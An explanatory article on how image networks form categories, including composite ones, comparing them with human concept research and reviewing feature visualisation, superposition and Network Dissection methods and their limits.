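# Composite categories in image networks, and how the networks' visual concepts compare with human ones

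## What a category is in an image network and in a person

An image network is a neural network that takes in or produces images. Some name the object in a photograph, some convert a photograph into a list of numbers that other software can search and compare, and some make a new picture from a written description. All of them group images. For example, a network that names dogs gives the same output for thousands of photographs that differ in almost every pixel. Engineers supply the training images and often the names of the groups, but training determines which images the network puts in each group.

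An image network's categories do not always match the ones people use. A network may join objects, parts or properties that people put in separate categories, forming a composite category. Studying a network's categories therefore involves finding them, including the composite ones, and determining how closely they agree with human categories. This comparison requires some account of what human categories are, which psychologists have debated for half a century.

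### From pixels to categories

A classifier is an image network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Its input is the image's pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. These numbers pass through a stack of layers of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. In a convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of where some pattern occurs. Units in the next layer take those maps as input and can respond to arrangements of patterns.

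A feature is the property of images that a unit responds to, and features grow more complex with depth. *Inceptionism*, a Google research post (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), describes networks of 10 to 30 layers. The first layer may respond to edges and corners, the middle layers to components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to entire buildings or trees.

Just before the output, the network represents the image as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its embedding, h. For each class, the final layer has a list of weights w of the same length and a constant b. It computes the class's score, w·h + b, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and adding b. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. A weighted combination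 of units like w·h is called a direction because the weights pick out a line through the space of possible embeddings. Directions matter because a feature can be spread across several units instead of having its own. A network can even store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

Training begins with random weights. For each labelled photograph, the software computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. Apart from the weights, the loss depends only on the pixels and the label, so using any pattern that helps to predict the label will lower it, whether or not a person would count that pattern as part of the object.

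An image encoder's output is the embedding itself. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images with their captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training moves the embedding of a photograph closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Because images and texts share one space, a user can sort photographs without a list of classes fixed in advance, by writing descriptions ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and checking which description's embedding is closest to each image's.

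A diffusion model runs the other way, from text to image. During training, random noise is added to a photograph, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy image and the embedding of its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, often over tens of steps, with every estimate conditioned on the user's text. Up to a scaling factor, each estimate gives the score in a second, technical sense, which is the direction in which the noisy image must change to become more probable given the text. The network has no output labelled "dog", so its category of dogs shows only in how the word changes the picture.

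### Three things that people call composite

A class can include things that usually appear with its object. When Mordvintsev and colleagues computed images of what their classifier classified as a dumbbell, the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached. A single unit can respond to unrelated things, and researchers call such a unit polysemantic. One unit in InceptionV1, a much-studied classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A generator can also produce a hybrid on request, a single object that combines two categories, such as a boar and a toaster.

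These are separate phenomena with different causes, and evidence for one is not evidence for another, even though each can produce a strange picture with two things in it.

The arm and the dumbbell presumably became joined because they appear together in the training photographs. An investigator can test this by showing the network a dumbbell on a bare floor, then a flexed arm with an empty hand, and measuring how much the class score changes. Cats and car fronts share a unit without that history of appearing together. Later layers may treat them as one kind, or other units may keep them apart while the shared unit serves two purposes. To find out which, an investigator has to examine the directions the unit contributes to and what happens in later layers, because a photograph of a cat on a car bonnet would not distinguish the two possibilities.

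The boar-toaster needs another approach, because the network may have no category of boar-toasters. It may have combined two ordinary categories for the first time when it received the request. The examination therefore starts with whether the picture shows one object or a boar standing next to a toaster, whether both categories are recognisable in it, and whether people would accept the result as a single kind of thing. Such pictures are easy to misread. The "Pig-Snail" that Mordvintsev and colleagues produced from a photograph of clouds looks like a hybrid, but nobody had asked for one, and the picture does not show that the classifier had a class for such creatures.

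### How people form categories

In the oldest account, a category has a definition, and anything that meets its conditions belongs to the category. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes two problems with this account. Philosophers have produced very few definitions that survive counterexamples, and the account does not explain why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify apples faster.

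Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed that the things a word covers may share only a family resemblance. If letters stand for attributes, the members might be AB, BC, CD and DE, where each overlaps with a neighbour but no letter appears in all four. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this with 400 students, who listed the attributes of 120 items, 20 from each of six broad categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. An attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and the sum of an item's attribute scores measured its resemblance to the rest of the family. These totals closely followed other people's ratings of typicality, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two; for fruit the figures were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis think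 this explains why people wrongly feel sure that all fruits have many attributes in common, since the fruits that come to mind first do.

A person may store a category as a prototype, which summarises the properties that members typically have, or as a handful of remembered examples, which psychologists call exemplars, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, compared the two ideas on photographs. They used features from a convolutional network to describe each image and fitted models of both types to more than 300,000 human classifications. Both types came near the reliability of the human judgments, whereas earlier work with simple artificial stimuli had favoured exemplars. The result supports using the network's features to describe what people see. It does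 not show that the network's own classes work as human categories do, because psychological models fitted to human answers did the categorising.

Categories also form hierarchies. A collie is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argue that one level in such a hierarchy is basic, the level at which categories best reflect which attributes occur together in the world. They measure this with cue validity. The validity of a cue for a category is the share of the cue's occurrences that fall in that category, so if 80 of every 100 winged things were birds, wings would have a validity of 0.8 for "bird". A category's validity is the sum of the validities of all its attributes, so it can exceed 1 and is not a probability. "Chair" scores higher than "furniture", whose members have little in common, and higher than "kitchen chair",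 whose members share most of their attributes with other chairs.

Four kinds of evidence pointed to the same basic level. Basic categories are the broadest ones whose members share many attributes, call for similar bodily movements, and have similar outlines that remain identifiable when averaged into one. Two cars overlap in shape far more than a car and a motorcycle do, but two sports cars overlap only a little more than two cars. Rosch's team had predicted from anthropologists' work that oak and maple would be basic, but she reports in *Principles of Categorization* that the basic category for their American subjects was "tree", apparently because the subjects knew too little about trees to list what sets an oak apart.

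These categories rest largely on what people can observe or do with an object, but people also group things by causes they cannot see. In an experiment by the psychologist Frank Keil, children hear about a porcupine that someone has altered to look like a cactus, and say what it is now. By the age of four or five, they tend to answer that it is still a porcupine. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) reviews four decades of such findings on psychological essentialism, the intuitive belief that some categories have an underlying reality beyond their surface appearance. This belief works as a placeholder, in that a child can be certain that something inside makes a porcupine a porcupine without any idea of what it is. For comparisons with machines, it matters that children reason this way when an adult has told them what the thing is, but more often rely on looks, especially shape, when they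 have to sort objects unaided.

Researchers dispute how far essentialism extends. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, described an invented social group to 240 American children and found that the four- and five-year-olds attributed its traits to upbringing. This limits the theory, though results for social groups have always varied the most, and studies across many cultures find that people essentialise animals. The evidence on substances is less clear. The psychologist Barbara Malt found that people think most of the liquids they would not call water are still mostly H₂O, so use, source and location seem to matter more than chemistry. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, followed up her experiments by testing Italian chemists and lay people, and found that the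 chemists' concept of water does include H₂O to some degree. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, a paper on beliefs about descent, notes in its survey of the field that purpose often determines how people categorise hammers, phones and other artefacts.

Most researchers have stopped debating which of these accounts is correct. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they now accept that people use prototypes, exemplars and small theories of hidden causes, and rely on different ones at different times, even for the same subject.

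### Where a network and a person can differ

An image classifier has much less information than a person. Two of the four marks of a basic category concern outlines, which a photograph records. Photographs show the movements people make when sitting down on a chair only indirectly, and they show almost nothing of a porcupine's insides. If the porcupine is perfectly disguised as a cactus, its pixels are the same as a cactus's, so a classifier that maps pixels to labels can only return "cactus".

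The labels used to train image networks carry human knowledge, but many are narrower than the categories people normally use. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, note that the usual training set, 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection, has mostly narrow labels, including 120 breeds of dog. The choice of labels affects what a network learns. They trained identical networks on the same photographs with either 30 basic labels (banana, van) or 10 broad ones (fruit, vehicle), then matched new images to the average embedding of each basic category. The network trained on basic labels was right 80% of the time, and the one trained on broad labels 66%. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) argues that because classifiers depend on labels, any likeness between their categories and human ones may well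 come from the people who put the training set together, not from the network's design or the way it learns. Agreement on the labels is therefore weak evidence of agreement on anything else, and it helps to split the comparison into four questions.

One difference between a person's category and a network's is what the category includes. People don't count the arm as part of a dumbbell, and they still recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor. A network that has learned to include the arm may still score well on ordinary test photographs of dumbbells, because most of them show an arm.

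People and image networks can also arrange categories differently. A person sees huskies as similar to malamutes and unlike teapots, and groups all dogs under one familiar name. Training a network to tell classes apart does not by itself preserve this arrangement. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes neural collapse, a pattern that emerges late in a classifier's training, when it makes almost no errors on its training images but the loss is still falling. The average embeddings of the classes spread out until every pair is equally far apart. At that limit, the last layer would place the husky as far from the malamute as from the teapot. Earlier layers need not show the same pattern, so how similar two categories appear can depend on which layer an investigator measures.

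Networks that learn from human text have that text as another source of order in their categories. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, asked two vision-language models, which take images and text together, to describe the main subject of 28,250 photographs in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 used the basic-level word for 60% of them and Molmo for 52%. When the prompt had the models speak as experts, the rates fell to 54% and 49%, and human experts also shift away from basic-level words. These results are modest evidence for a human-like basic level, because the study's threshold is 50%, which Molmo barely exceeds, and because it counts every reply without the expected word as a choice of some other level, though some of those replies may have been wrong.

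A person and a network can put the same photographs in the same category by using different cues. The difference shows only when the cues conflict, as when an object has the outline of one thing and the surface of another. The cue preference researchers have measured most is shape bias, the tendency to go by shape rather than texture or colour. Reliance on function or hidden causes is harder to test with pictures alone.

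Human categories often fade out through poorer and poorer examples, although people draw some boundaries sharply. Young children, for example, insist that it would be wrong to call a cat and a dog the same kind of animal. A fully trained classifier resembles a prototype model in how it chooses a class. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) tracked how often a network's decision on a test image differed from choosing the class with the nearest average embedding, and the disagreement shrank towards zero as training went on. But neural collapse also draws the training images of a class so close together that the differences among them become negligible, whereas in people such differences make a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. The standard classifier also cannot reject an image. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed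 classes, so a photograph of something outside the list still receives a label from it.

People can make up a category on the spot, such as things to sell at a garage sale, and use what they know to decide what belongs in it. A network with a fixed list of classes can't do this. An encoder like CLIP can compute the similarity between the phrase and any photograph, but someone still has to choose how similar a photograph must be to count as a member.

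## Visualising what a unit or a class responds to

To find out what a network has put into a category, investigators usually start by looking at images that make the unit or class respond strongly. They can search for such images in a collection of photographs or compute new ones. Computed images often look strange, and people have read a great deal into them, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how the procedure works and how it can mislead.

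### Searching for images and computing them

To search, an investigator runs the network on a large collection such as ImageNet, records the unit's response to each photograph, and displays the few with the highest responses. For a convolutional unit, the usual measure is the average over its response map. Vision transformers, a newer design, divide an image into a grid of patches, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that features in their early layers often respond to only a few patches, sometimes just one. Displaying those patches rather than the whole photograph makes such features easier to identify.

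Searching has a more serious weakness for studying composite categories, because things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably all be of birds and would show beaks, claws and blue sky too, so nothing in them would single out the feathers.

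Computing an image, which researchers call activation maximisation or feature visualisation, is an attempt to get round this. Let x be the pixel values of an image, a(x) the response of the chosen unit, and R(x) a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The aim, in the form that Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give it, is to find the image with the highest value of

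a(x) − λR(x)

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The network's weights stay fixed and only the pixels change. The search starts from random noise. At each step the software shifts, rescales and rotates the image by small random amounts, runs it through the network, and computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the effect of a small increase on the objective. It then moves all the pixels a little way in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the standard guide to the method, used 2,560 steps per image, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes of scale of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

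The investigator also chooses what a(x) measures. It can be the response of a unit at one position, its response over the whole image, or the score of a class. Olah and colleagues got clearer pictures of classes by maximising the score before softmax turns it into a probability. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of the other classes fall, so maximising it may produce an image with little of the class in it.

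Some layers give clearer pictures than others. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers the layers of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The early layers give textures. In the middle layers, some units respond to wheels or houses, and some respond only to dogs on leashes, which is a good candidate for a composite category. In a later layer, one unit responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, which look alike. The pictures for the last layer before the output are mostly "nonsensical collages".

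### What the penalties do

Without a penalty or other precaution, the search produces noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activate the unit but in which a person can't recognise anything. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that a person may not notice but that change a classifier's answer. The patterns seem to arise partly because many layers shrink their maps by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

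One remedy is to penalise fine detail, either by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. This suppresses genuine edges as well as noise. The random shifts and rotations disrupt patterns that excite the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place, so the search favours patterns that survive small movements. A third remedy describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and rescales them so that the search no longer favours the fine ones. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends.

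These techniques worked on networks of GoogLeNet's generation but failed on larger ones. When Fel and colleagues applied them to a vision transformer, they got images with far more fine detail than photographs have. Their own method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at its average over ImageNet and changes only the wave's phase, or where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search can still produce recognisable things while keeping a natural mix of coarse and fine detail.

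*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the responses inside the network have the same statistical distribution as the responses to a set of real photographs. It does not maximise any response. A ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, assigned 29% of the MACO images and 99.9% of the VITAL images to the class they were supposed to depict. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognised 13% of the MACO images, 67% of the VITAL images and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' descriptions of the VITAL images were also closer to the true class names.

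That makes VITAL pictures easier to recognise, but it also brings back the weakness of photographs. For a class, the reference images are chosen at random from that class. If most photographs of dumbbells include an arm, an image that matches their statistics will tend to include one too, whether or not the arm raises the class score. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each response by its relevance to the unit.

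Generative models can constrain the image even more strongly. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, describes a method that searches for a text prompt that makes the diffusion model Stable Diffusion produce an image that excites the chosen unit. The results look like photographs, but it is hard to tell whether a given part of the picture, such as an arm on a dumbbell, comes from the classifier or the generator.

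A single image can also give too narrow a picture of what a unit responds to. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the search produced eyes and downward-curving edges, as if the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then computed several images together and added a diversity term, which penalises them for resembling one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and the photographs that activated it most included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For another unit, the diversity term brought out cats, foxes and cars, a sign that the unit was polysemantic. The term needs careful tuning because forcing the images to differ can add unrelated details, including eyes. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best weight for the term could differ even between two units in the same layer.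 For each unit, they therefore looked for the largest weight at which the images still activated it at least as strongly as any photograph did.

### The dumbbells and the pig-snail

The best-known computed images come from the 2015 Google post on Inceptionism. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise and gradually changed it to look, to the network, more like a given class, such as "banana". They found that this worked only if they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They proposed using the images to check what a network had learned. For example, a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, but its colour and size don't matter, and an image of the network's "fork" might show whether it had learned the right properties.

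The dumbbell images, which included muscular arms, failed this check. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that perhaps none of the training photographs showed a dumbbell without an arm. This is a guess, since the post gives no count of those photographs, but it fits how training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. Birkett (2015), in *What the dog-fish and camel-bird can tell us*, compares the network's mistake to believing that cherries exist only on top of ice cream sundaes. In her view, a network that works by correlation cannot distinguish what usually accompanies an object from what the object must have.

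The computed picture is better evidence here than photographs would be. If every photograph of a dumbbell contains an arm, the highest-scoring photographs will contain arms even if the class score depends on the metal alone. The search started from noise, and the constraint on neighbouring pixels does not favour arms, so an arm most likely appeared because adding one raised the score. However, the search maximises the score, and a dumbbell on a bare floor might still score high enough for the network to classify it correctly. The picture therefore supports the claim that the arm counts towards the category, but not Birkett's stronger reading that the network requires one.

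The pig-snail came from a different procedure, now known as DeepDream. The investigator supplies a photograph and picks a layer, and the software amplifies whatever that layer already responds to. Olah and colleagues give the objective as the squares of all the layer's responses. The derivative of a² is 2a, so each unit affects the change in the image in proportion to its current activity. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, it slightly excites units that respond to birds. The next step makes the cloud more bird-like, which excites those units more strongly. Repeating this enough times produces a detailed bird in the sky.

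What appears depends on the layer, the training images and the photograph. Lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers add whole objects. The network that Mordvintsev and colleagues used on the clouds had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so it had many units that respond to parts of animals and few that respond to other things a cloud might resemble. The results included the pig-snail, a camel-bird, a dog-fish and an "Admiral Dog". In other photographs, horizons filled with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

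The pig-snail image can arise without the network having a category of pig-snails. The objective adds up responses over all units and all positions, so a snout raises it and a spiral shell next to the snout raises it further, whether or not they belong to the same animal. The outline of the cloud makes them look like one animal, and the name came from people who saw the result. Showing that the network has such a category would require finding a unit or direction that responds much more to the combination than to a pig and a snail side by side.

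Birkett also takes the animals in the clouds as a sign that networks over-interpret their input, while a person still sees a cloud. The experiment can't support that, because the experimenters added the feedback. A classifier normally processes a photograph once, without altering it, and the post does not report the network's output for the original clouds.

### Whether the images help people predict a unit

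If a visualisation explains a unit, a person who has studied it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit in GoogLeNet and nine that produced its lowest responses, and had to pick which of two new photographs excited the unit more. With computed images as the examples, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With ordinary photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

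A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking. When participants saw just one image that strongly excited the unit, they scored 65% if it was computed and 73% if it was a photograph. Experts on these networks did no better than lay people. Units that researchers had hand-picked for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine networks and 767 units, and collected 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. Neither more weights nor more training images improved people's accuracy. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet.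 Computed images helped people less than photographs did in every network where the team tried them.

They then made the task a little harder for two of the networks. They drew the photographs in the middle of the screen from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still very strong, rather than from the extremes. Accuracy with computed images dropped almost to chance. People had learned something about what activates a unit most, but little about photographs that activate it slightly less.

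Even the original scores may be too high. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test using middling images, which carry almost no information about the unit, in place of the nine strongest. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still look at the images with the lowest responses and rule out the photograph that resembled them. After allowing for this, the transformer scored higher than the ResNet-50, the reverse of the published order. Borowski's single-image results don't have this problem, because those participants saw no low-response images, and the scores are much lower than 82% and 92%.

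Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two other tasks. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature responds, and then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described it in words. The features were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labels and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size. Features confined to small regions were easier to understand. These scores don't measure how much the MACO image contributed, because everyone also saw the photographs.

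### Networks that produce misleading images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's visualisation is completely wrong. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from images produced by the visualisation search, which is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything close to a photograph. They then added a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is not. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

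Another version needs no added classifier. Computed images excite units much more than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added components that activate only when the response exceeds anything a photograph causes. With these, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change. Both tricks require access to the network's weights, which the developer has, so an outside auditor who receives a network from its developer cannot rely on visualisations alone.

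For ordinary networks, their comparison of the paths that images take matters more. They computed an image that scores highly for each class of an unaltered InceptionV1, ran it through the network, and measured at every layer how closely the responses matched those to photographs. They scaled the measure so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the computed images scored close to 0, so the responses to a computed cat were about as similar to those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizza as to those for photographs of cats. The match improved only in the last third. The mismatch extends into layers that respond to parts of objects, whereas different textures in the earliest layers alone might be harmless.

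Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can reliably infer from such images. Someone who knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are, can predict the midpoint for every other image and never be wrong by more than half the range. No rule for reading the visualisation is guaranteed to do better, because for any unit in a neural network there could be another with the same two extreme images for which the rule's prediction is wrong by at least that much. This is a worst-case result, and trained units may usually be more predictable, but an investigator needs evidence from outside the visualisation to know that a particular unit is.

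Defenders of feature visualisation made their main argument before these results. In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that the method would never give a complete understanding by itself, and recommended combining it with photographs and other tools. They valued it for separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, and recommend visualisations for exploring and forming ideas but not for confirming them.

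*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) extended the method to Stable Diffusion, using directions from a sparse autoencoder. The images that activated one direction most strongly had no object or texture in common. The computed images for that direction all showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and when the researchers looked again at the first set, they found the same diagonal composition. Few people would have guessed it from those images alone. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and studied one layer of one model, so the result shows that the method can suggest a good hypothesis, but not how often it does.

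### What to check before trusting a visualisation

The starting image can leave traces in the result, so it helps to repeat the search from several random starts and to use the same starts for unrelated units. Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a house-like shape while preparing the starting image for one unit, then found the same shape for unrelated units that shared its random start. The settings also need varying. One of their features looked like a muddy crowd until they increased the random shifts and rotations, after which it looked like a set of cables. They could accept the cables because the images that activated the feature most strongly also contained them.

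A very high response does not show that the picture is a good one. Two of the units that Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualised without a sparse autoencoder responded at 14.3 and 11.7, several times their normal levels, but the pictures were mixtures of animal fragments or mostly noise. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a computed image that excited a model of the brain's face area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did, and warns that this does not make the image a face to the model in any everyday sense. For a class, the investigator can feed the picture back into the network to check whether it gets the intended label, then compare its path through the layers with that of real photographs.

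An interpretation that survives these checks still has to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. The investigator should write the interpretation down and choose the photographs before looking at the unit's responses to them. Some should be likely to excite the unit only moderately. If the visualisation suggests a composite category, the set should also include photographs of each part without the other. People's confidence in an interpretation is a poor substitute for this test. In the tests by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, but their clicks were least accurate for it.

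## Telling a composite category from a unit that mixes unrelated things

InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The unit may represent a strange category that includes both, or it may just store two ordinary features together. The photographs and computed images that activate it most strongly fit both explanations equally well. The network learned to tell cats from cars, which are separate classes in ImageNet, so something outside this unit must distinguish them. This makes shared storage the more likely explanation but doesn't prove it, because a middle layer could still use a group that later layers divide again.

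### Why unrelated features end up in one unit

A layer of n units defines a space with n dimensions, and each embedding is a point in it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, every feature has its own direction w in this space. The embedding is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength x of its feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

A later unit computes w₁·h to read off feature 1. If all the directions are perpendicular, the reading depends on feature 1 alone, but n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. This makes superposition possible, provided the network tolerates small errors in the readings.

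"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that small networks trained on artificial data can store more features than they have dimensions. One network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

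In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully present, the reading for each neighbour is 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) instead of 0. A threshold can remove an error of that size. But if the two features on either side of a third are present together, the reading for the absent third feature is 0.62, while the readings for the two that are present are only 0.19 each. The scheme therefore works only if such pairs rarely occur together.

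With five feature directions in two dimensions, the units must mix features. If one corner of the pentagon lies on the first unit's axis, that unit's output rises for three of the five features and the second unit's output rises for two. It also follows that a network can store cats and car fronts together with little interference if few photographs show both, unlike dumbbells and arms, which often appear together.

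Elhage and colleagues regard "cat + car" as a mixture of features, not a feature. They use a working definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own unit. On this view, the cat-and-car unit exists because the network's size is limited. They caution that it is very unclear how much of their small networks' behaviour carries over to real ones.

Superposition is the most widely accepted explanation of polysemantic units, but *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work showing that they can also arise by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours few active units. A unit can mix features even when the layer has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two units, a cat raises the output of both, and a car raises the first and lowers the second. The first unit is polysemantic, yet the sum of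 the two outputs measures cats exactly and the difference measures cars. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions units that respond to both "poetry" and "dice", but such a unit is not proof of superposition by itself.

### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) checks what a unit responds to by comparing the places where it responds with regions that people have labelled. The labels come from Broden, a collection of images assembled for the paper, and cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, the software finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It enlarges the unit's response map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold. For each label, it then computes the intersection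 over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that have both the mark and the label, divided by the number that have at least one.

Suppose a unit covers 1,000 pixels, of which 500 lie on cats and 400 on cars. The images contain 800 cat pixels and 700 car pixels in all. The number of pixels that are covered by the unit, lie on cats, or both is 1,000 + 800 − 500 = 1,300. The 500 is subtracted because adding the two totals counts the shared pixels twice.

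| Label | Pixels with the label | Of these, covered by the unit | Pixels in either set | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 800 | 500 | 1,300 | 0.38 |
| car | 700 | 400 | 1,300 | 0.31 |
| cat or car | 1,500 | 900 | 1,600 | 0.56 |

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a label if its score for that label exceeds 0.04, and they keep only the label with the highest score. They would list this unit as a cat detector and leave out its score for cars. A count of cat detectors made this way can therefore include many polysemantic units.

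The labels describe the strongest responses reasonably well. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the method can't find a concept that nobody has labelled, and Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there.

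Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a weighted combination of all 256. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and produce the same output. Training had therefore aligned some features with individual units far more closely than a random rotation does. However, a unit can count as a detector for one concept and still respond to a second, unrelated thing.

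### What a good score for "or" leaves open

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method to combinations of labels joined by "and", "or" and "not". There are too many combinations to try them all, so their software starts with single labels, keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one label, and repeats this up to a length of ten labels. This search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a method guaranteed to find it, assuming that no formula covers a pixel that has none of the formula's labels.

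Mu and Andreas applied their search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average overlap score rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. One unit that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" responded to sports grounds in general, except football fields, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

They then examined 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic and 69% to have a meaningful combination of labels. Ten of the meaningful units had a specialised version of a label, such as "(water or river) and not blue". Another 50 had labels with related meanings, such as different kinds of tower. The remaining 28 had labels with no obvious connection, but the photographs had something in common. One of these units, with the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape", responds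 to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

So the score of 0.56 for "cat or car" doesn't show whether the unit represents a composite category or mixes unrelated things. Part of the improvement comes from the search itself, because the best formula of up to two labels can never score lower than the best single label. More importantly, the score depends only on which pixels the unit covers. A unit that responds to one unlabeled feature, such as two bright round spots side by side (eyes or headlights), could cover the same 900 pixels as a unit that responds to two unrelated features, such as cats' ears and number plates.

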